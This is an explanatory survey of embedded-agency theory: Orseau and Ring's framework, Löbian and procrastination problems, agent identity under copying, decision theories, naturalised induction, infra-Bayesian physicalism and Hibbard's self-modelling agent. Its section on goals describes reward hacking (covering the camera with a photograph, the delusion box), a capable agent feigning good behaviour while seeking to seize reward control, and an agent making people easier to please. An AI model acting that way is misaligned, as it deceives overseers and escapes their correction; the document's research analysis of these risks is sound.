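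To approve the new version by this route, the agent has to know that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same proof system, the agent has to prove this within that system. Such a proof would imply that the system is consistent, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The argument therefore fails even for an obviously harmless rewrite if the agent uses the standard axioms of mathematics. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*, after a related theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

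Adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are true makes matters worse. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so waiting does no harm. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

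Ranking programs by their results avoids the paradox. Let u be 1 at every moment after someone has pressed the button, and 0 before that. A program that always waits has a value of 0, however convincing its reasons, while a program that presses the button immediately has a value close to 1. But only someone who can work out what each program will do can make this comparison. A self-improving agent judging a successor more capable than itself may have to rely on general reasoning about it, and the paradox arises in that reasoning.

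Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. An agent can start with a strong proof system and give each successor a slightly weaker one that the stronger system can prove reliable, but an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. A more promising method allows endless rewrites, but only for claims that one can check up to any given time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*". Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of discounted totals, like the one in Orseau and Ring's formula, can take this form if the utilities and weights are computable. Their agents reason by formal proof, which they admit is unrealistic for the physical world, although they expect similar problems in systems that use probabilities.

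### What counts as the agent's death

If an agent exists from the first step and nothing can destroy it, there is no need to ask what makes it that agent. Orseau and Ring list, but do not answer, several questions that arise once the world computes the agent. Does the agent's identity lie in its initial program, its utility function or somewhere else? Where is its boundary? What does it mean for it to live and die? If some set of bits now forms an intelligent agent, which kinds of environment are most likely to have produced it?

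For the purpose of choosing a program, the designer can settle the matter by writing u. Suppose the agent can build a second heart elsewhere on the grid, and each heart has an independent 0.8 chance of surviving the next step. The second heart raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.96 if u is 1 as long as any heart exists, but it adds nothing if u counts only the heart in the original cells. The designer might also not care whether the original agent survives. If u depends only on parcels, a warehouse robot that builds a better robot and then erases itself may have the highest value.

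Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, uses the framework to address an old puzzle about personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth, then builds an exact replica on Mars, and asked whether the traveller has arrived or died. Leuenberger reads πₜ as a "mind-state", a description of a whole brain at one moment, and takes ρ to be a universal prior updated on the traveller's present mind-state. The expected total utility is then a weighted sum over possible mind-states, where the weight of each roughly halves for every extra bit needed to describe it given the present one.

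Leuenberger proposes comparing the weight a person should give to a mind-state after teleportation with the weight they should give to an ordinary mind-state after the same length of time. Teleportation is an acceptable way to travel if the ratio is close to 1 and equivalent to suicide if it is close to 0. Death is a matter of degree on this view, and a replica whose mind-state took ten more bits to describe than the ordinary one would count for about a thousandth as much. But no program can compute these description lengths, and Leuenberger calculates no actual ratios. The proposal also assumes that similarity of description is what matters in survival, which is a large part of what philosophers disagree about.

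*The Multi-slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) places each agent in a *slot*, such as a computer, and lets the environment copy the agent to other slots or delete it from its own. An oracle with unlimited power runs the agents, and the environment cannot read their code, so the model omits much of space-time embedding to focus on identity. Even in this simplified model, an agent's future has no single definition. It could mean the rewards of all its copies, the rewards in its current slot, or even the rewards in a slot chosen by counting through the prime numbers. Mathematically, the last definition is as valid as the other two.

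The companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents*, compares two of these definitions. A "contentist" agent identifies with its information, and it plans for all its copies. A "locationist" agent identifies with its slot. The paper first considers two agents that know how their environment works. Each can stay where it is for a reward of R′ per step, or let the environment move it to another slot for a reward of R. The contentist moves whenever R is greater than R′. The locationist stays if R′ is above zero, because it places no value on rewards in any other slot.

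The contentist becomes much more reluctant if the environment copies it first and deletes the original one step later. The original gets no reward during that step, and the contentist gives each copy half the weight. With a constant discount factor γ, always copying is worth R/(2 − γ), and never copying is worth R′/(1 − γ). The contentist therefore agrees only if R is more than 11 times R′ at γ = 0.9, or more than 101 times R′ at γ = 0.99. These thresholds depend on the equal weighting of copies, which Orseau admits is arbitrary. Still, a single step of overlap can greatly change the decision, even though one agent remains in the new slot in both cases.

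By contrast, ordinary AIXI with suitable experience accepts either procedure for any advantage in reward, however small, because it never expects to be the copy that the environment deletes. Every AIXI that is still there to make the decision has survived all its previous copyings, so its memory contains no evidence against either procedure.

A locationist that has to learn how its environment works can end up following habit. If the rewards for copying and staying are equal, and someone makes the agent follow a fixed policy for long enough, it will continue with that policy forever. This is because it assumes that it has always been in the slot that defines it and that changing its behaviour might move it out. An agent that has always teleported keeps teleporting, and one that has never teleported stays where it is.

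## Choosing a program and choosing an action

The formula for ranking space-time-embedded programs maximises only over the designer's choice of π₁. Orseau and Ring conclude from this that genuine choice belongs only to whoever defines the initial program, before it starts interacting with the world. On this view, when a warehouse robot appears to pick an aisle, the world is running the bits that someone put there.

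### Who does the choosing

The argument takes up only a few lines of their paper. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. After the start, the environment computes everything the program does.
2. The robot's later "choices" are therefore results of that computation, and apart from chance they could not have come out differently.
3. A genuine choice requires more than one option that the chooser could really take.
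4. Before the start, the designers really could write any program that fits within l bits.

So the designers choose and the robot does not. Orseau and Ring leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Orseau and Ring then admit the difficulty that the programmers are part of the environment too. The environment computes a programmer's brain just as it computes a robot's processor, so the first two premises apply to both, and the fourth is no more true of the programmer than of the robot. They accept that the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions, much as a program generates a whole sequence of symbols in Solomonoff's theory.

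That leaves two consistent positions. The first is that nobody really chooses. The second is that something can choose even though the world computes it, in which case a robot that compares two aisles and takes the shorter one is also choosing. The programmers have no special kind of choice on either view, but the formula requires only a list of candidate programs and a prediction of what would follow from each.

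### Another program or another action

A designer asks, "What if we had built another program?" Someone judging a finished robot might ask instead, "What if this program had acted otherwise?" The second question is odd if the program is deterministic, because its code and input determine its output. Supposing a different output is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The designer supposes only that the disk held different bits, which is an ordinary possibility. The designer's question is also more specific, because thousands of programs would have turned left where this one turned right, and they would do different things afterwards.

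Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* gives an example of an agent that chooses an action badly. The agent wants only money and can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own code and the rules of its world. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, this agent takes the $5.

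Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5.
2. P would then be true. Its first half is obviously right, and its second half is true because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever the "if" part is false.
3. So a proof of P would guarantee that P is true, and the agent's proof system can establish this.
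4. Löb's theorem says that a system able to establish this about a statement can also prove the statement. P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent's own action makes the misleading statement true. Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs can also fail to evaluate an action. Ordinary conditioning requires them to divide by the probability of taking the action. If they know they won't take it, that probability is zero and the action's value is undefined.

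The designer has no such trouble, because one program takes the $5 and gets $5, and another takes the $10 and gets $10.

An agent could try to learn what its other actions lead to by occasionally acting at random. Demski and Garrabrant think this often works, but not when others respond to what kind of agent it is. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A rare random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent could learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though an agent that stole routinely would never get the job. Ranking whole programs avoids this mistake because it counts losing the job among the results of running a program that steals.

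### The Heating Up game

Soares calls his game with the box of prizes and the thermometer the *Heating Up game*. No model that separates the agent from its environment can express this game. Suppose two programs send the command that releases all ten prizes, at the same moment and after the same earlier actions. The first has just calculated the command and is hot, while the second read it from memory and is cool. In the game, the first gets nothing and the second gets ten prizes. But any separated environment receives the same actions from both programs, so it has to treat them identically.

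In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested that the agent could receive heat sensor readings as observations and learn which of its actions made it hot. Soares replied that the Legg–Hutter measure has no channel carrying heat from the agent to the environment. A separated environment would have to compute the sensor readings from the agent's actions alone, so the hot program and the cool one would get the same readings.

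Making heat part of the action would provide a channel, but AIXI would then treat its temperature as something it could choose. It could pick "open the box" together with "stay cool", no matter how long it had calculated. Soares accepts that some agent with a high Legg–Hutter score might succeed with a heat channel, but he thinks AIXItl almost certainly would not, because it can't consider computing less for a few rounds.

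When the agent is part of the world, it is harder to say what else it could have done. If a robot takes one prize, it seems natural to judge it by whether it could have taken ten. Soares points out that the answer depends on the particular environment and on the robot's hardware. And if both the robot and the world are deterministic, it isn't clear what it means to ask what would happen if the robot produced an output that it doesn't produce.

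Designers who rank programs don't need to answer that question. Suppose they can't reverse the hash themselves, but could write a program that spreads the calculation over several days. They think this program has a 30% chance of keeping the computer cool enough.

| Program | Chance of success | Prizes if it succeeds | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one prize | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Calculates at full speed | 0% | 10 | 0 |
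| Calculates slowly | 30% | 10 | 3 |

The slow program is the best of the three, and would remain so at any chance above 10%. The ranking requires working out what would happen if the machine ran each program. As Soares remarked in the same discussion, this yields a prediction, not a counterfactual, so nobody has to say what the one-prize program "could have done". These predictions may be very hard to make, but it is clear what they are about.

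### Newcomb's problem

The world responds to how a program computes in the Heating Up game, but in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, it responds to what someone expects the program to do. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. Before the player chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the million in the closed box if she expects the player to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Suppose the player is a program, and the predictor predicted its choice by examining its code.

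| Program | Prediction right (99%) | Prediction wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

A designer who wants money should install the first program. It earns more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

*Causal decision theory*, which judges an act by what it causes, still recommends taking both boxes. By the time the player acts, the million is either in the box or not, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. A designer can accept that theory but install the program that takes one box, since the predictor reads the code after the designer has written it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) notes that a follower of causal decision theory would also eagerly commit, before the prediction, to taking one box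 if she could.

Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to take one box without having committed to it in advance. In their theory, the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs, including inside the predictor's model of the agent. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe computing the same sum. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives a similar explanation, in which the player and the predictor's simulation of the player are two beings "tethered together" with shared interests.

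Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish supposing that the agent used a different process from supposing that the same process reached a different conclusion. Their theory depends on the second supposition, while a designer choosing between programs needs only the first. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a full version of the theory would need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of when two algorithms count as similar.

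The two suppositions can also lead to different decisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who knows that having children would make them miserable, but who would value existing even then. This person believes that their father faced the same choice and followed Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. If the theory advised against having children, the person would probably not exist, so it advises having them. A designer who could rewrite only this person's program would make them choose not to have children, because rewriting it can't change what the father did.

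### The best program and the rational act

Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, also denies that we can tell which act is rational by working out which program is best to build. An engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime has to consider how others will treat it. If someone gave bad options to every agent that followed Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the engineer would be wise not to build such an agent, but that would hardly show that the theory was false.

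Schwarz's main example is blackmail. A person can avoid ruin by making a one-time payment of $1 to a blackmailer, and Schwarz thinks it would be insane to refuse. Someone known to refuse would probably never have received the threat, but refusing now can't prevent a threat that has already arrived.

The engineer's answer depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who will pay. Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000, paying costs $1, and the blackmailer threatens only those it expects to pay. At 99% accuracy, a program that refuses is still threatened 1% of the time and loses $10,000 on average, while a program that pays loses 99 cents on average, so the engineer should build the one that pays. Refusing, which Schwarz calls insane, becomes the better design only when accuracy exceeds about 99.9999%.

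Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's problem is fair, unlike some other cases. They agree that one can invent a world to reward any silly rule, such as always taking the alphabetically first action. But such a world rewards agents for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor fills the boxes based only on which ones the agent will take. This distinction may help decide which theory of rational action is right, but it doesn't affect the designer's ranking of programs, which would count a penalty for having the wrong code like any other loss.

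*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse and takes up the suggestion that the two sides are trying to do different things. The distinction between programs and acts supports that reading, since one can consistently hold that the best program takes one box and that the act of taking one box is irrational. Schwarz recommends designing agents whose goals differ from their designer's. For example, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission would refuse blackmail, and its refusal would be rational given its own goals.

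Hibbard dismisses Newcomb's problem as irrelevant to designing agents for our universe, because it assumes a predictor who is infallible or nearly so, and says Hutter made a similar remark in 2005. Schwarz also thinks such situations practically never arise. Both are probably right about people, but software is easier to predict, since anyone with a copy of a deterministic program, the same inputs and enough computing time can run it to see what it will do.

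Hibbard defends the agent against prediction by giving it a private source of random numbers and an extra action that means "choose at random". The agent learns from experience what this action is worth, and uses it when every predictable action does badly. That would help in matching pennies, but in Newcomb's problem being predictable is an advantage. If a program tossed a coin and the predictor could only guess, the program would average $500,500, a little over half of what the predictable one-boxer gets.

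### The view from outside

These examples are easy for a designer because someone has already described the world with a gap where the program goes. Demski and Garrabrant consider producing that description most of the work. To try different agents in the five-and-ten problem, a designer must first divide the universe into an agent and everything else. An agent inside the world can observe only what follows from the output it gives, not how the world would respond to its other possible outputs.

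"Embedded Agency" objects that Orseau and Ring's definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it, whereas embedded agents "don't have the luxury of stepping outside of the universe". This is a fair objection if the definition is meant to explain how an agent should think. It has less force against using the definition to compare programs, as long as the designers can treat their own decision as separate from the world they are predicting.

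Designers choosing a program sometimes face Newcomb's problem themselves. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes before anyone has written the program, after studying the designers and predicting which program they will install. Whatever is in the closed box, installing a program that takes both boxes will bring in $1,000 more than installing one that takes only the closed box. Yet designers who install the program that takes only the closed box will, on average, end up far richer.

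Orseau and Ring's formula can give either answer, depending on how one interprets the probability of what follows π₁. If the designers treat π₁ as evidence about the world, including themselves, then installing the one-box program makes it more likely that the closed box is full, and that program scores higher. The two-box program scores higher if they instead treat π₁ as a choice made with everything earlier held fixed.

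But treating π₁ as evidence gives wrong answers in other cases. Suppose half of all warehouses are calm and half are hazardous, and a robot's program can include safety checks. A robot with checks fetches 95 parcels an hour in a calm warehouse and 55 in a hazardous one, and a robot without them fetches 90 and 50. Companies include the checks in 10% of calm warehouses and 90% of hazardous ones. A designer who doesn't know which kind of warehouse this is and conditions on the program will expect 86 parcels an hour without the checks and 59 with them. The checks look harmful only because companies install them mostly in hazardous warehouses.

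So the ranking of programs depends on which decision theory is used. Vanessa Kosoy makes this point in *Intelligence metrics and decision theories*, where different decision theories correspond to different notions of a maximally intelligent agent.

### Kosoy's updateless metric

Kosoy's own measure uses *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to before learning its present situation. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. When her card is low, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always does that, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one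 half and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice hides even a low card, as a designer choosing her program before the draw would want. The method works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation.

In *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, Kosoy defines a program's intelligence as the value of choosing it in answer to the question "what should I program into my robot?" The calculation starts from a rough built-in model of the universe, which includes the robot and can include the programmer. Kosoy rejects simply conditioning on the program, for the kind of reason the safety checks illustrate. Kosoy instead supposes that a decision-making algorithm outputs the program, and limits the reasoning about this supposition so that it stops before reaching a proof that the algorithm outputs something else. This gives sensible values in simple versions of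 Newcomb's problem, because working out the consequences of each output takes little reasoning, while working out which output the algorithm will give takes a great deal.

This version had a serious weakness. An agent that discovered even a small early violation of its built-in model would lose all grounds for trusting its own mind. A simulated brain whose model represented it as made of real particles would lose those grounds as soon as it learned that it was simulated.

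Kosoy's revised metric avoids this by using two universes. In the ideal universe, X, the agent's machine always works as designed. Information can reach it through its sensors, but nothing can break or alter it, so the agent is separated and there is a clean gap for a program. The physical universe, Y, comes from the universal prior and need not contain a perfect copy of the machine. Leaving out some technical detail, the intelligence of a program q is

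I(q) = average over X and Y of [the estimated utility of Y, supposing that the process behind X loads q]

Nothing in X can cause anything in Y. They are related only because similar computations may occur in both, as in two calculators. If whatever produces the robot's program in Y resembles the process behind X, we can learn something about the robot by supposing that the process loads q. A program scores well if its imperfect, breakable copies in Y produce a lot of utility. The decision is therefore as clear as in the separated model, but it still takes into account heat, forklifts and predictors in the physical universe. The same reasoning applies to an agent that meets its exact copy, as in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma.

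The hybrid still requires supposing a mathematical falsehood. The process behind X loads one particular program, so for every other q the metric has to estimate what would follow from something impossible. Kosoy does this by weighing proofs that q leads to high utility against proofs that it leads to low utility, giving shorter proofs more weight. Demski and Garrabrant warn that misleading proofs like the one in the five-and-ten problem can also be short, so this weighting may not be enough. Kosoy and Appel later took a different approach in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Each hypothesis there covers both computations and physical states, and a mathematical operation determines which computations the physical universe is running.

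## Where the designer's probabilities and goals come from

To rank programs with Orseau and Ring's formula, a designer needs ρ, the probabilities of what will follow from running each program, and u, the value of each course of events. The formula specifies neither, and small changes in either can change which program is best, as the Game of Life example showed. Most criticism of the framework concerns ρ.

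### The objection that ρ is unspecified

Soares wants a theory of how an agent could learn about the world that computes it. He accepts that Orseau and Ring describe the problem people face when they build an embedded agent. But their description requires a ρ that already contains our beliefs about the world, so it explains little about how anyone could arrive at them.

Hibbard wants equations that a machine could at least approximate. He considers the framework elegant, and it can express any way of embedding an agent in its environment. But it gives no method for calculating the values of ρ, because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes. AIXI's definition includes one, since the agent's past percepts determine the current weight of each hypothesis.

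Wyeth and Hutter think that space-time embedding seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but that it assumes too little to convince them that it is a useful theory of intelligence. They don't elaborate, but they might mean that it predicts too little about behavior. AIXI's definition implies that it will explore when it expects information to be worth the reward it gives up. The definition of the best space-time-embedded program implies nothing about how that program behaves until someone supplies ρ and u, and depending on that choice the program could be anything from a stone to a chess champion.

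### What the original paper offers in reply

In a footnote, Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of ρ as a universal distribution biased by whatever relevant knowledge people have, because nobody is certain what the true environment is. They would also accept a single accurate model of the real world, though they call that arguably unrealistic.

The designer can add the bias by starting from the universal prior and updating it on existing records. If the warehouse's records show a near miss on every shift, the update gives more weight to hypotheses in which forklifts leave their lanes, which strengthens the case for a robot that watches for forklifts.

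Hibbard describes another way, which is to add built-in functions to the language the hypotheses are written in. A hypothesis can then call a built-in law of physics instead of defining it. If the law takes 500 bits to write out and 10 bits to call, building it in multiplies the weight of a hypothesis that uses it by 2^490.

The designer has to rely mostly on this added knowledge. The footnote appears where Orseau and Ring define their earlier self-modifying agent, which runs on a fixed machine. Under space-time embedding, ρ must also predict what the computer will do with the bits of π₁. A universal prior without added knowledge contains no information about the computer's particular processor, so the designer has to supply its instruction set, its failure rate and the state of its battery. Engineers have much of this information for ordinary robots.

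Leuenberger tries to use much less information, updating the universal prior only on a person's present mind-state. He argues that this state already contains all the relevant knowledge available to that person. After the update, the distribution still covers sequences that represent physical objects of every kind, as well as brains. Leuenberger sets most of these sequences aside because people can hardly influence whatever utility the sequences have. The method also doesn't transfer directly to a designer choosing a robot's program, because the relevant knowledge is in the designer's head and not in the bits of π₁.

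Orseau and Ring state the problem but don't claim to have solved it. They say their equation precisely represents the goal of people trying to build artificial general intelligence, but admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". They hope the framework will help people work out what information a solution would need, such as the fact that our universe allows intelligent agents to last for a long time, partly because skulls protect brains.

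The critics are right that the value V is not a definite number until someone chooses ρ. The Legg–Hutter score needs only a choice of reference machine to be a definite, though uncomputable, number, but this advantage is limited because that choice can change the ranking of agents almost arbitrarily. The objection doesn't show that Orseau and Ring have misdescribed the designer's problem. Fallenstein and Soares consider Orseau and Ring's framework a better fit for the real world than the traditional one.

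Orseau and Ring have not shown that anyone could find a good enough ρ for the programs they care about most. Predicting what a route table will do is fairly easy. But to predict what a program will do after it has learned more about the world than its designers know, the designers would need a theory of how such a program learns, which Soares says is missing.

### Learning from inside a larger world

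The name for this missing theory is *naturalised induction*. Soares explains it by comparison with Solomonoff's problem, in which a predictor receives a sequence of bits from a separate machine and has to predict the next one. Stating that problem precisely requires a set of possible environments, a way to score predictions and a weight for each environment. Solomonoff's theory has all three, but for a predictor inside its environment they become open questions:

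1. Which worlds should count as possible? Almost no computable world contains the predictor, so it would be strange to test it in all of them. To test it only in worlds that contain it, one needs a definition of "contain", and nobody has found a satisfactory one. The set must also include the real world, whatever its physics turns out to be. Scientists once thought that the world was Newtonian, and an agent that can outgrow its programmers' science shouldn't be limited to the physics they believe in.
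2. What counts as learning well? An embedded predictor can build new sensors, or change the world to make it easier to predict. A robot that switches off the lights can predict its camera image perfectly, but it is unclear whether it should get credit for this.
3. How much weight should each world have? Simple worlds should presumably have more, but it may be hard to define simplicity without knowing what kind of thing a possible world is.

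Solomonoff's own method considers every computable environment, including the real one, so the predictor has to be larger than its environment. Limiting the method to short, fast programs makes it computable, but the predictor then "would assign zero probability to its own existence", in Soares's words. Suppose a predictor considers all programs shorter than 20 bits and runs each for up to 1,000 steps per turn. There are about a million of these programs, so the predictor may need a billion steps per turn. Any world that contains the predictor has to carry out those steps too, which puts it far over the 1,000-step limit, so the predictor has ruled out every such world.

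No later evidence can correct a prior probability of zero, since Bayes' rule leaves it at zero. But the limited predictor may still predict well. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that a Bayesian mixture can never do much worse at prediction than any hypothesis it contains, even if all of them are false. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 10 bits. So if some short, fast program predicts the robot's surroundings well, the limited predictor soon will too.

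If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, their weights may swing back and forth forever, events given a probability of 70% may not happen 70% of the time, and the agent may be badly mistaken about averages, hidden quantities or causes. An agent that has to act needs to get at least some of these right. Existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that one of its hypotheses is true.

An agent can also have the true hypothesis and still be unable to use it. The rule of the Game of Life fits in a sentence, but working out its consequences for a large grid can take more computation than an agent has. An agent that can't calculate the probability each hypothesis gives to an observation doesn't know how to change its weights. Uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs is called *logical uncertainty*. MIRI reports that if an agent simply updates on each consequence it proves, its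 beliefs oscillate wildly. One early attempt at a better method, *Logical Induction* by Garrabrant and colleagues, requires only that nobody can exploit the agent with bets based on quick calculations.

Designers are smaller than the world too, so they face all these difficulties when they estimate ρ.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism is one formal answer. It starts from a defect in how separated agents describe the world. A separated agent's hypotheses have to predict its own inputs, and the laws of physics alone don't do this. Each hypothesis therefore also needs *bridge rules* that translate, for example, from quantum fields to the pixels of a camera. These rules can be far more complicated than the physics.

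In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of an AI whose pixels all turn black because someone throws a towel over its camera. The AI might consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever its pixels are all black. Physicists would dismiss this at once, because nothing in physics makes one camera special. But for a separated agent, "all pixels are black" is a very simple event, so the hypothesis is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics.

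In Kosoy and Appel's theory, hypotheses about physics and computations describe the world from no particular point of view, and the agent must locate itself in them. Roughly speaking, the universe is running a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output. An agent that knows its own code can check whether the world would look different depending on which hand that code raises in response to a red room. If it would, the hypothesis implies that the agent will see a red room. This is one possible meaning of "contain" in Soares's first question.

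The theory replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, so that an agent can handle a world too large to model completely. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day, and the bits on even days follow a simple rule while those on odd days follow no rule it has considered. Kosoy says that an ordinary Bayesian agent may fail to learn the simple rule, because its mistakes on odd days distort the weights it gives its hypotheses. A set of distributions can specify the even days and leave the odd ones open, so the agent can have a true hypothesis that doesn't describe the whole world.

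The agent can never be certain that a program is not running, because a finer description of the universe might reveal it. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it would assume that any program it wanted to prevent was running. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never makes things worse by the agent's standards. Such an agent can't prefer an empty universe to one full of suffering, although many people would.

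Kosoy has called this the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote a year after publishing it that every known solution meant accepting something philosophically strange. The original article also doesn't prove any limits on how much the agent may lose while it learns. Its ideas do suggest simple limits for agents that can find out which universe they are in through an experiment that loses them almost nothing. So the theory defines learning from inside the world, but provides much less evidence that its agents would learn well.

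### Goals about the world

Choosing u raises similar problems. Soares imagines an agent that receives a video stream and gets a reward whenever the video shows smiling human faces. An agent with a high Legg–Hutter score would very likely put a photograph of smiling people in front of the camera and keep it there. The same flaw made several agents use the delusion box.

Better sensors don't remove the flaw, because the agent achieves the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward. People often fail to foresee the easier ways. Soares cites an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used tracks on its board as a radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Having people hand out the rewards and penalise tampering doesn't help much either. A capable agent might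 behave well while people controlled the rewards, and meanwhile look for a way to take control from them.

Orseau and Ring's u can avoid this because it doesn't have to depend on the agent's inputs. A designer can assign value to people being happy and none to photographs of happy people. But the designer then has to specify which states of the world count as people being happy.

Soares shows how hard this is with a goal that seems much easier to define. Suppose the aim is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Scoring an agent requires counting such atoms in a model of the world. But the model may be any program that predicts the world well, and it may have no part labelled "atom". *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding which parts of an unfamiliar model correspond to the things a goal refers to.

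Suppose a designer gives model A a weight of 10% and model B a weight of 90%. Model A is a list of atoms and their bonds, so a short routine can count the right kind of carbon atoms. Model B consists of the values of quantum fields at every point in space. Both models correctly predict that a certain program will make a diamond with 1,000 of these atoms. If the designer uses the counting routine on both models, it finds 1,000 in A and none in B, so the program's expected score is 100. As evidence for B accumulates, the score falls towards zero, even though the predicted amount of diamond hasn't changed.

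The designer could instead require every hypothesis in ρ to describe the world as a list of atoms. Each hypothesis would then need its own bridge rule for turning quantum fields into atoms, so this would only move the work of finding the atoms from u to ρ.

People seem to keep their values when their understanding of physics changes, and MIRI suggests this is because everything they value belongs to high-level descriptions of the world. A jeweller who learns quantum mechanics, for example, still knows what a diamond is. A designer can therefore judge a simple robot's results by looking at them. The goal has to be written as a formula when a program must pursue it using a model that its designers don't understand, and nobody knows how to write such a formula in general.

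Infra-Bayesian physicalism handles this by defining goals in terms of computations. Kosoy told Filan that an agent that wants paperclips would first need a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined. It would then want the universe to run that model with many paperclips in it. The same goal applies whether the universe consists of particles, fields or strings. But the agent would value a simulated paperclip as much as a real one, so a similar agent built to make diamonds would be of little use to a company that wants real diamonds.

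### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

*Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (Hibbard, 2014) proposed an agent that uses its own experience to estimate what it needs to know. The design is meant for machines that can improve their own hardware, because AIXI-style planning can't properly evaluate those improvements. An agent with a slow processor can't work out what it would decide with a fast one, since that calculation needs the fast processor and the environment keeps changing while the agent computes.

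The self-modelling agent looks back at how well things went after each of its past actions. If hᵢ is the history up to round i and t is the present round, the recorded value of the action taken in round i is

[u(hᵢ) + γ·u(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(t−i)·u(hₜ)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Here γ is a constant discount factor. The numerator is the discounted utility from that round until now, and dividing by the denominator scales it up to estimate the total over an endless future.

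Suppose a robot's utility is 0.4 in each round and γ is 0.9. Actions taken long before any upgrade have a recorded value of about 4. The robot earns nothing in the round when someone fits a faster processor, but it earns 0.6 in every round after that. One round later, the recorded value of the upgrade is only 2.84, because the lost round still has a large weight. Three rounds after the upgrade it is 4.26, and it eventually approaches 5.4. The robot now has evidence that upgrades are worth more than continuing as before.

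The agent adds these values to its record of actions and observations, then looks for the program with the highest product of prior weight and the probability it gives to the whole record. It uses this program to predict the value of each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It doesn't plan beyond that action, so it never has to simulate its improved self.

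Diogo Ferreira found an approximate relationship between a chess program's search depth and its rating, which designers can use to predict the strength of an improved program before building it. Benja Fallenstein made the same point about Hibbard's agent in an email quoted by Hibbard (2015). If an agent's average score has risen significantly with every hardware upgrade, even a model far too small to simulate the world can predict that another upgrade will raise it again.

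Hibbard's later book adds a training plan. The agent first learns about the world while safe substitutes act for it. Its designers then force various upgrades, random choices and kinds of damage on it, so that it learns what each is worth. It chooses its own actions only after this training.

The book also bases u on human values. People view visualisations of possible futures and judge them. This avoids ontology identification, since nobody has to find what corresponds to happiness in the model's code, but it relies on the visualisations showing everything that matters.

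An agent with this goal might gain by making people easier to please. Hibbard therefore has it compare how people rate the results after its action with how they would have rated the same results before it. If their ratings have risen, the action gets a value of zero, though one version of the rule uses only the average change. This rule seems too broad, because it would also penalise an action that taught people to appreciate something good.

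The agent can be computed in principle because Hibbard assumes a finite universe. Physicists estimate that ours can hold no more than 10^120 bits. In practice, the resources needed to find the best model grow exponentially with the length of the record, so any real version would have to be an approximation.

Hibbard gives up several things to make the agent computable. The proof that a separated agent won't modify itself doesn't apply to this one, because it only approximates the best choice, doesn't calculate its own future decisions, and runs on hardware that the world can alter. Hibbard doubts that any proof could guarantee that an embedded agent will keep to its designers' intentions, and recommends estimating the risk of failure and reducing it, for example by not letting the agent act until the estimated errors in its model are small enough.

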